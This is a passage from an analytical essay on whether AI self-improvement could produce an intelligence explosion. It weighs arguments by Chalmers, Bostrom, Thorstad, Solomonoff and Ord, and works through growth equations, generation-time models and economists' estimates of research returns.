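Chalmers saw three ways in which the proportionality thesis could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these, but argued that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a next gain well above 10 per cent. As evidence, he compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed "nothing of importance", even though he thought the difference in their design ability was relatively small.

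Thorstad has two objections to this example. First, it is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries or run into bottlenecks. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. The numbers above support this objection. The observation is too rough to distinguish steady gains from gains that shrink by 3 per cent a generation, and over many generations that difference determines whether there is an explosion.

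He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed what he did. If so, design ability does not simply increase with intelligence. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but then the example no longer fits, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was small.

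Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with little direct support, though they do not show that it is false. Chalmers has another argument, which does not depend on Turing. A series of small improvements might get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes the system worse, but he thinks this is less likely because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, which leaves many possible routes upwards. A designer can also see a promising design some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". This gives us reason to expect that better designs exist and that machines can find some of them, but it does not show that the gains will stay the same size.

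Computer chess can't settle whether machine intelligence would rise rapidly after matching ours, partly because the rate of progress depends on the scale used to measure it. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) shows that chess programs gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate for over 30 years, while their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms grew exponentially. If intelligence behaves like an Elo rating, exponential inputs bring only linear progress. But Ord points out that the same progress is exponential on a scale based on the odds of winning. Also, being good at chess does not make a program good at designing chess programs. A fair test would have to compare AI researchers of different ability by the quality of the systems they build.

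### Faster researchers

The speed argument does not depend on the proportionality thesis, because it requires AIs only to think faster, not to become more intelligent. In the speed explosion, AIs design the processors they run on. Their speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another six months, and so on, with the total time approaching a limit of four years.

Yudkowsky used this series in a 1996 article, but not as a forecast. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) explained that he meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback. He said nothing justified assuming that the doublings would go on forever, or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human engineers. He also thought the scenario was pessimistic in one respect, because it left out any increase in intelligence.

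Chalmers added an increase in intelligence to the increase in speed. If each generation is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, both pass every finite level within four years. This requires every part of the work to speed up along with the thinking. If building each new generation of chips instead adds a fixed three months, however fast the designers are, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold rise in intelligence take a little over 16 years rather than just under four. The formula also no longer reaches infinity at any date, because the time between generations never falls below three months. According to Ord, such a date exists only if that time falls towards zero fast enough, which he considers highly unlikely.

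Progress could still be rapid with a delay of this kind. The first ten doublings would take about six and a half years and make the machines about a thousand times faster. Step 3a does not require anything to become infinite, so the limit at four years is the least important part of the argument.

The speed argument depends on whether computers are the researchers or only their tools. The post *Sustained Strong Recursion* asks how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they had to use computers from 1998, and how much they would speed up with computers from 2018, then ten years in the future. The human engineers would think at the same speed in both cases, so their progress might change much less than the speed of their computers. The argument avoids this limit only if machines have taken over the thinking, so it relies on step two.

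Faster thinking alone might amount to something close to superintelligence. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thinks the gap between this being and us would be at least as large as that between a human and a dog. He uses the example to show that something like a singularity could happen even if intelligence itself is near its limit.

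Faster thinking would speed up some kinds of work more than others. Much of the effort in the Manhattan Project went into building plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinkers would still have had to wait for those. Pure mathematics would involve much less waiting. Even then, speed helps only with problems that a mind could eventually solve, which is why Vinge remarks that a thousand years of fast thinking would not give a dog human insight.

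Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) treated speed explosions and intelligence explosions separately. Chalmers agreed that the boundary is hard to draw and was willing to let definition settle whether faster thinking counts as greater intelligence. The label matters little to someone worried about what machines might do, such as completing a Manhattan Project in one second.

### More researchers

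Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, relied mainly on the number of machines, although Chalmers credits him with the speed argument. Training the first machine with a researcher's ability would be very expensive, but training the next would cost little because people could copy the contents of the first machine's memory. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science. Ten thousand copies would therefore roughly match them, and he thought it would take about ten years to build that many.

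Solomonoff assumed that the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, so adding enough machines to double the research community would cut that time to two years. The same money would then buy more machines, which would make computing cheaper still.

In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. After 40 years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. If $10 million a year was then spent on more machines, his equations reached infinity in about 11 years. Ten times the spending shortened this to less than five years, and a tenth of the spending lengthened it to about 21 and a half. Solomonoff warned that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought it very likely that the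 research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

As with speed, this argument doesn't require any machine to be more intelligent than a person. But it assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, which is doubtful when the researchers are copies of each other. A commenter on the forum post *rebooting the singularity* objected that each human researcher brings different training and ideas, while copies of an AI share the same blind spots. The post is about a paper that its author wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought in reply to Thorstad and other critics.

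The post's author answered with the example of Ava, a talented researcher at a laboratory that can expand either by copying her or by hiring more people. Copies of Ava would begin with the same ideas, but they could work on different problems and learn different things. New recruits come from a limited pool of talent, so their average ability falls as the laboratory hires more of them. The commenter accepted that a few copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to suffer from groupthink.

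The commenter's worry is stronger for very large numbers of copies, which the copying argument needs. A laboratory with ten thousand copies could train them differently or use several different models, though it would lose some of the savings. Solomonoff thought that large numbers might even be an advantage. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that people can exchange ideas only through language, which carries limited information, whereas the parts of one large machine could share information quickly and in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with *n* times the processing capacity to be much more than *n* times as productive.

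Running AI faster or making more copies of it increases the amount of research, but does not directly make the AI more intelligent. Ord calls the result of running AI workers more efficiently a "labour explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because the extra workers could also try to make AI more intelligent. Their progress would depend on how much research each further gain in intelligence requires.

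### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom, a philosopher, made this relationship the centre of his account in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad presents it, the rate at which machine intelligence rises depends on two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion requires high optimization power and low recalcitrance at the same time, for long enough. Bostrom argued that the rise to superintelligence was very likely to be fast (minutes, hours or days) or moderate (months or years).

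In Bostrom's main example, people apply a constant amount of effort and a system's ability doubles every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as many units of ability as the one before for the same effort, so the effort needed per unit falls in inverse proportion to the system's ability. Bostrom then lets the system contribute to its own design. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

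These figures follow if people keep up their original effort and the system adds its own, which equals theirs at first and then grows in proportion to its intelligence. The table uses the same assumptions and starting speed but varies how recalcitrance changes.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months |
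| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years |

Intelligence doubles within a year and a half in all three cases, so an observer might easily mistake the last case for the first. The result depends almost entirely on whether further progress gets easier or harder, and the first doubling is only weak evidence of which will happen.

Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. After the first brain emulation, for example, researchers might quickly find ways to simplify it or emulate other people's brains. Thorstad accepts this, but says it shows only that the first improvements may be quick. Bostrom conceded that returns might soon diminish. Thorstad gives the same reply to Bostrom's arguments about better hardware and training on more text. Bostrom had suggested that a system could become more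 capable by absorbing the Library of Congress, but Thorstad points out that humanity already has this knowledge and is not superintelligent.

This last reply is not entirely fair, because no person has read more than a tiny part of the library. A system that could draw on all of it at once might make connections that nobody has made. Training on enormous amounts of text has helped produce much more capable models than most people expected in 2014. But those gains also took large increases in computing power and research, and developers can use the same library only once. The gains are therefore better evidence that improvement can continue for years than that it gets easier.

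Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight in software might be enough, or that AI might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself quickly. Thorstad says that these suggestions restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it. He is right that they are not evidence, but the possibility of a breakthrough is still a reason not to treat the slow cases in the table as certain.

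The 18-month example also depends on history, because Bostrom described its rate of improvement as roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Thorstad objects that computers have not become more intelligent in proportion to their processing power, and that research effort was far from constant, since the effort needed for chip research grew eighteen-fold over several decades. If progress took more and more effort, the history suggests that recalcitrance was rising, not falling. Bostrom could keep the example as a hypothetical case, but then he would need another reason to think that AI will resemble its first row.

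Some philosophers have defended the singularity hypothesis against these criticisms. *Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments behind it and is less vulnerable to the objections. It also defends the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur. This at least responds to Thorstad's demand for evidence, because it replaces the single case of Turing with measurements from machine learning.

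*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the critics, concluding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improving AI could still bring changes that matter for safety within a short time. This claim is much easier to defend than Chalmers's, since a machine could be dangerous without being as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. But a rise in intelligence large enough to create new dangers could still be too small to transform the world.

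## When does self-improvement accelerate, and when does it slow down?

Self-improvement accelerates if better machines add to research faster than research gets harder, and it slows down if they don't. The simplest way to make this exact is a differential equation, which gives the speed at which a quantity changes at each moment. Let A stand for the ability of AI systems, starting from 1. Then

dA/dt = k × A^p

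The left side is how fast A is rising. The constant k sets the overall speed, and the exponent p sets how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, k × A^(p−1), which can behave in three ways:

- If p is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.
- If p equals 1, the growth rate stays at k. This is exponential growth.
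- If p is less than 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

The speed explosion, in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before, occurs when p is 2. A table by Ord shows that the slowing cases vary widely. When p is 0, A rises by the same amount each year, and when p is 0.5, it grows roughly as the square of time. When p is 0.999, it eventually grows as the thousandth power of time, which is slower than exponential growth but still very fast.

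A keeps growing in all of these cases, even when p is far below zero. This is a limitation of the equation, since real progress might reach a ceiling. Anyone who expects a ceiling has to add it to the equation.

### Crowding and harder ideas

Economists have an equation for research that gives p a concrete meaning. In several growth models from the early 1990s, the growth rate of technology depended on the number of researchers, so a growing research workforce made growth ever faster. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this did not fit the evidence from industrialised countries, and proposed a modified model. Its research equation is

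dA/dt = d × L^m × A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and d is a constant for how productive they are.

The exponent m measures crowding. If m is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The true value is probably lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If m is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by 41 per cent, and doubling progress takes four times as many researchers.

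The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and it combines two opposing effects. Jones explains in *Growth and Ideas* that earlier discoveries make new ones easier, but researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first. If b is 0, these effects balance so that a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. If b is 0.4, the growth rate produced by the same researchers falls by about 24 per cent each time technology doubles. If b is above 1, even the absolute amount of progress they make each year falls.

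With human researchers, any b above zero makes technological growth slow down unless the number of researchers keeps growing. In the long run, technology grows m/b times as fast as the number of researchers. That number depends on population growth in this model, so better technology does not by itself produce more researchers.

AI could remove that restriction. Suppose AI systems do all of the research, and let A now measure their efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers one unit of computing power can run. If C is the total computing power, the number of AI researchers is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

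dA/dt = d × (C × A)^m × A^(1−b) = (d × C^m) × A^(1+m−b)

If computing power is fixed, everything in the first bracket on the right is constant. The equation then has the same form as the one at the start, with p = 1 + m − b. Growth therefore accelerates when m is greater than b. This would be a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms and training methods rather than more hardware. Strictly, though, the equation describes only a labour explosion.

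When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^m. But the next improvements are harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^b. If m is 0.5, the growth rate rises by about 7 per cent when b is 0.4 and falls by about 7 per cent when b is 0.6.

Even in the slowing case, where b is greater than m, efficiency settles into exponential growth if computing power, C, grows exponentially. With m at 0.5 and b at 0.6, efficiency eventually doubles five times for every doubling of computing power. A laboratory that buys enough chips to keep its computing power growing exponentially can therefore keep making fast progress in software without an accelerating loop.

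### How long a thousandfold gain takes

Suppose computing power is fixed and efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it in one year, so k is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The table shows how many years further gains take for three values of m − b.

| m − b | Twofold | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Billionfold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 12.6 | 14.4 |
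| 0 | 1 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 29.9 | Never |
| −0.1 | 1.04 | 14.4 | 43.0 | 100 | Never |

In the first row each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 0.97 years, the second 0.90 and the third 0.84, and the whole endless series adds up to 14.4 years. After ten doublings efficiency has risen about a thousandfold, so the same chips can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, and the growth rate is twice what it was at the start. In the last row the growth rate has halved by that point. (The figure 14.4 appears twice by coincidence, because 2 is almost exactly 10 to the power of 0.3.)

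Accelerating growth reaches a thousandfold gain only twice as fast as slowing growth, but it reaches a billionfold gain eight times as fast, so the sign of m − b matters more the further ahead one looks. The sign also matters more when m and b are further apart. A thousandfold gain takes about 2.8 years if m − b is 0.5, and about 88 years if it is −0.5.

These times also depend on k, the initial speed. The amount of research might jump when AI takes over, because a laboratory could have far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones. If that made initial growth ten times faster, all the times in the table would be a tenth as long. A thousandfold gain would take under nine months in the accelerating case, one year in the exponential case and a little over 17 months in the slowing case. The formula in the first row would reach infinity after 1.44 years.

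Whether growth accelerates is therefore a separate question from how fast it is. Suppose one laboratory starts at ten times the original speed but slows down, with m − b at −0.1, while another starts at the original speed and accelerates, with m − b at 0.1. The second takes 13 years to catch up, by which time both have improved ten-billion-fold. During the first few years, people would have much more reason to worry about the slowing laboratory.

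Ord similarly thinks that if AI made research ten times faster, it would bring many of the dangers of an explosion even without changing the shape of the curve, because a decade of human-only progress would happen every year. That speed-up may be hard to get, since if m is 0.5, it takes a hundred times as many researchers of the same quality.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with A^p, any growth that is faster than exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a feature of the particular formula and not of accelerating growth in general. He starts from the broader equation

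dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be almost any function that stays positive. When A is at a given level, a small further gain takes a time equal to the size of the gain divided by f(A). Adding up these times for all the gains from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, A reaches infinity after that much time, and Ord calls the growth "singular". If the total is infinite, A is finite at every date. For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the total is 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. For f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the total is infinite.

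The function f(A) = A log A lies between these. The growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so A grows faster than any exponential, but it would still take infinitely long to become infinite. A grows as a double exponential. With a suitable unit of time, it is squared in each period, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

Multiplying by further logarithms, as in A log A log(log A), gives triple exponentials and so on, but A still doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Raising the last logarithm to a power even slightly above 1 makes A reach infinity in finite time, as with f(A) = A(log A)².

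Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred A log A because he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also distinguishes growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from faster-than-exponential growth that approaches infinity only over unlimited time.

Total progress could plausibly be proportional to A log A if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn a little from each other. But this requires that neither crowding nor harder ideas reduce progress at all. Ord therefore admits that this case would be little more than an interesting footnote if improvement were a continuous process.

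### Improvement in cycles

In a differential equation for self-improvement, every small gain feeds back at once. In practice, developers have to finish training a better model before it can help with the next one. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds in steps, because the sound takes time to travel back to the microphone. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. That is too short for most people to notice, and a continuous equation describes the rise in volume well enough. A cycle of AI development, by contrast, can take months or years.

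To model this, let Aₙ be the ability of AI after n cycles. Each cycle adds an amount that depends on the current level:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If f(A) = A² again and A starts at 1, A is 2 after one cycle, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version reached infinity after one unit of time, but with cycles A stays finite however fast f grows, because a finite number of finite steps gives a finite total. Faster-than-exponential growth without reaching infinity in finite time was a narrow possibility in continuous time, but with cycles of fixed length it happens whenever the gain per cycle rises more than in proportion to A.

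Cycles can also get shorter. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth cycle. His theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, even though there are infinitely many of them.
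2. Aₙ passes every finite level if the cycles continue for ever.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. If A can never pass some finite level, no number of cycles will take it to infinity. A finite total time and unbounded growth in A are therefore both necessary. Together they are also sufficient, because infinitely many cycles then finish within that total time and take A past every finite level.

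For A to reach infinity, generation times must fall towards zero fast enough. Suppose the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The times approach zero, but their sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so A never reaches infinity. Cycles shorten in this way if the tenth generation of machines works ten times as fast as the first, the twentieth 20 times as fast, and so on. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that this steady rise in speed is too slow to produce an infinity, but that a rise with the square of the generation number is fast enough.

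The two conditions are independent, so a process can grow too fast for people to respond to without being singular, and a singular process can grow slowly for almost its whole history. Ord compares two processes. Suppose that in each, A starts at 1 and the first cycle takes one year. In the first process, the generation times fall as 1/n and each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. It is not singular, but after four cycles, a little over two years, A has 620 digits. In the second, the generation times fall very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A. This process is singular and reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, but after a century A is only a little over 500.

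The generation time is also easy to confuse with the doubling time. An AI that improves in one-year cycles might take A from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. A then doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so its average doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and then six weeks. Doubling times also shrink in the speed explosion, but there each doubling is one turn of the loop, so the turns themselves get shorter, whereas here every turn still takes a year and A never reaches infinity.

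For this reason, Ord thinks singular growth is much harder to achieve than economists' equations suggest, and expects that any faster-than-exponential growth will probably not be singular. This seems right, because training a model, running an experiment and making a chip all take some minimum time. But it weakens the singularity argument less than it might seem to, since step 3a does not require growth to become infinite.

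### How an explosion might end

Ord thinks generation times will probably fall for a while and then reach a minimum. The loops that could improve AI take very different amounts of time. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and finding a better way to train a large model might take months. In seconds, an AI can redesign its scaffold, the software around it that manages its tools and instructions. But the shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes a system better, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed.

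If each cycle still improves AI by the same percentage when the generation time reaches its minimum, an explosion would have these phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth, as they did before AI took part.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycles, so the growth rate climbs and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time stops falling, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
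4. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

A made-up example shows how much difference a minimum cycle length makes. Suppose each cycle improves AI by 10 per cent. The first cycle takes a year, and each later one is 10 per cent shorter than the last. Without a minimum, the cycle lengths add up to ten years, at which point the formula gives an infinite level of AI. If no cycle can take less than a month, about the first nine years are the same. By then AI is almost ten times better than at the start, and it then roughly triples every year. At the ten-year mark, it is about 23 times its starting level.

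Tripling every year is still very rapid improvement. Within another six years or so, this AI would be more than ten thousand times better than at the start, unless it had reached the ceiling. How serious an explosion becomes would then depend on the minimum generation time and the height of the ceiling, both of which the simpler equations leave out.

Several things could limit how far self-improvement goes. Intelligence itself may have limits, because even a perfect reasoner would need to run experiments and could not predict every chaotic system. Long before reaching those limits, AI might reach the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or lack training data about things people rarely put into words. It could also stall because of weaknesses in the system that began the process. If so, two intelligence explosions that started from different systems might end at different levels, and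 neither would necessarily produce a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine.

The third phase is exponential only if each cycle adds a fixed percentage. If each cycle adds a fixed amount instead, progress becomes linear once the generation time stops falling. Ord finds the exponential version quite plausible but gives no data for it, and the percentage gain from each cycle could shrink as new ideas become harder to find.

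### What a short record can show

Laboratories can measure how much research they put in and how much progress they get out, and could use this to estimate p. Ord warns that returns over a finite period can neither establish nor rule out that growth is heading for infinity, so an estimate above 1 would not be proof of it.

This is because the date when A becomes infinite depends on how fast A grows at every higher level, including levels that nobody has reached. Suppose researchers find that p is 1.1 while A rises from 1 to 100. If later ideas are harder and p drops to 0.9 from then on, A never reaches infinity. A new method could also raise p above 1 after a long period of slowing growth. The theorem on cycles has the same problem, because both of its conditions concern infinitely many cycles and an observer has seen only the first few.

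Rising growth rates are also not enough to make an AI's capability, A, infinite in a finite time. Suppose A grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. This growth is faster than exponential, but A is finite in every month. The usual equation leaves out this case, because in it any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic. A would still be about 300 times its starting value after a year, so ruling out hyperbolic growth would not rule out very rapid improvement.

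Even if p never changes, its value is hard to infer from the first doubling, as in the variations on Bostrom's example. In the worked example, the first doubling takes only about 25 days longer when m − b is −0.1 than when it is 0.1, and measures of AI ability are too rough to detect that difference reliably.

A measured p above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 is evidence against one. Ord suggests also looking at whether p is rising or falling, and at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall. He proposes that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These would be easier to interpret than most measures of intelligence because they are in standard units of time.

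His warning matters more for predicting an infinity than for judging whether machine intelligence will rise rapidly. If p stayed at about 1.1 until AI was a thousand times more efficient, that increase would take about 7.2 years from the starting speed in the example, whatever happened afterwards. Predicting whether this will happen requires evidence about p only over that range, though even that is difficult to get.

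### Feedback across the economy

So far we have assumed that computing power is fixed or grows for reasons outside the self-improvement loop. But better AI can help design better chips and produce goods whose sale pays for more chips. Even if each of these activities has diminishing returns, together they can still produce accelerating growth.

Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives a simple case with two quantities, technology and capital (which includes machines and computers). Better technology raises output, and people invest part of the output in more capital. More capital then speeds up research, because machines have taken over some of the tasks involved. Growth is explosive if the following product, the "loop gain", is greater than 1:

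loop gain = s/(1 − a) × r/b

In this formula, a is the share of goods-production tasks that machines do, r is the share of research tasks they do, and s measures how much improvements in technology add to output. As before, b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The first fraction is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when technology improves by 1 per cent. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when capital rises by 1 per cent.

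Suppose that a, r and b are all 0.5 and s is 0.6. The first fraction is then 1.2 and the second is 1, so the loop gain is 1.2. A 1 per cent improvement in technology leads to a further improvement of 1.2 per cent, and growth keeps accelerating. If machines do only 40 per cent of the tasks in both places, the loop gain is 0.8 and each round of improvement is smaller than the last. A modest increase in automation can therefore take an economy across the threshold. The condition for a software intelligence explosion has the same form, with a loop gain of m/b.

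(The condition itself goes back to a 2019 paper that Jones wrote with two other economists, and whose proof contained an error. Jones had long wanted a simpler correct proof than the one a colleague supplied, and in December 2025 he got one from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to an "innovation network", in which research in one sector of the economy makes research in others more productive. The model has two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback runs between research sectors. For example, better software helps design hardware that then runs more AI researchers. Economic feedback occurs when increased output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which means that each dollar spent on running AI eventually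 brings in more than a dollar of output.

The condition depends on labour's share of income, the degree of diminishing returns in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. Davidson and his co-authors took values from earlier estimates of returns to research, and reported the main results in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, growth becomes explosive when that share reaches 13 per cent. Automating 8 per cent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes far more to explosive growth than automating one in producing ordinary goods, because hardware research has had much milder diminishing returns than other sectors.

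The jump from doubled growth at 8 per cent to explosive growth at 13 per cent is typical of a feedback loop near its threshold. As in Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction, the total effect of an improvement rises steeply as the loop gain approaches 1. It is twice the size of the original improvement at a gain of 0.5 and ten times at 0.9. An economist who saw only a moderate rise in growth might therefore think the threshold was much further away than it was.

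In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, the model reaches infinity within six years if software research is fully automated and 5 per cent of tasks are automated in other sectors. This case is well past the threshold. Davidson and his co-authors point out that an economy only slightly past it could take many decades to reach infinity, even though its growth is technically explosive.

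Both the six-year figure and the 13 per cent threshold also leave out bottlenecks. The model assumes that a large enough increase in automated work can make up for slow growth in the tasks that only people can do. If those tasks instead limit what the automated work can achieve, each additional AI worker adds less, and the growth they cause trails off. Davidson and his co-authors consider such bottlenecks important, but find that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This condition would have to be met in addition to the 13 per cent threshold.

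In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives bottlenecks much more weight. He observes that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of such weak links, so the large gains will come late. The gap between 13 per cent of tasks and the vast majority of weak links is largely due to different assumptions about how well plentiful work can replace scarce work.

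Ord's objection also applies to the six-year figure, because he counts this work among the models that use differential equations, in which improvements feed back instantly. Longer cycles of training and chip production would remove the infinity and delay the very fast growth just before it. The simulation is therefore better evidence that feedback between sectors could matter within years than that any particular event will happen in the sixth year.

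## Do harder problems and limited computing power prevent an intelligence explosion?

Harder problems and limited computing power would probably slow an intelligence explosion, but nobody has yet shown that they would prevent one. Both are part of Thorstad's case against step 3a. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow part can hold up a whole process, that physical resources are limited, and that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure how much these problems apply to AI research.

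### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and two other economists found that maintaining this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort, had therefore fallen by a factor of 18. The fall didn't slow the improvement of chips because the industry kept increasing its research effort.

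This shows that progress can get harder even while the trend stays smooth, but it is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Chips went through about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have sped up. Better chips did not add researchers because people did the research, but better AI software could have that effect once AI systems do the research.

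### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares progress with effort using a ratio called r, the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking. The corresponding ratio for Moore's law is about 5.

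Eth and Davidson illustrate r with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers, which take two researchers three months, and the third needs 18, which take four researchers four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing, and r is about 0.6. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and the infinite series of doublings fits into eight months. In this case r is about 1.7. The threshold is an r of 1, where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

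Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI did much of the work of estimating r from data. They compared how fast software in a field became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers grew. The table gives the central estimates that Forethought reports.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
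| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Forethought considers the vision estimate the most relevant to advanced AI, but that estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses newer estimates by Ho and Parker Whitfill, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Only one of the three 90 per cent intervals lies entirely above 1.

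Ho and Whitfill measured research effort roughly, by counting the authors who had published in each area, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. The estimates also mostly measure the computing power needed to train a system, while the number of AI systems a laboratory can run as researchers depends on the computing power needed to operate each one. On the other hand, the estimates leave out many improvements made after the main training, as well as new abilities, and Forethought thinks each of these omissions could mean that the true r is up to twice as high. It puts r at roughly 1 to 4.

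It then lowers this guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. The historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast, so researchers could keep looking for methods that work only at scales nobody had tried. With fixed hardware, they would run out of new scales. The reduction, whose size is a judgement, moves the range from almost entirely above the threshold to both sides of it.

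There is some evidence that the problem is real. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. The same doubt affects how to interpret recent progress at Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 post, reports the objection that spending on computing power has grown even faster than the abilities of the company's models.

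Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 because they estimate that the efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, as have the people and computing power devoted to research. They also cite an estimate of a tenfold annual gain in efficiency, which would make r about 2.1, while the 1.5-fold gain for small models would make it about 0.4. Whether the model predicts an explosion can therefore depend on the choice of efficiency measure.

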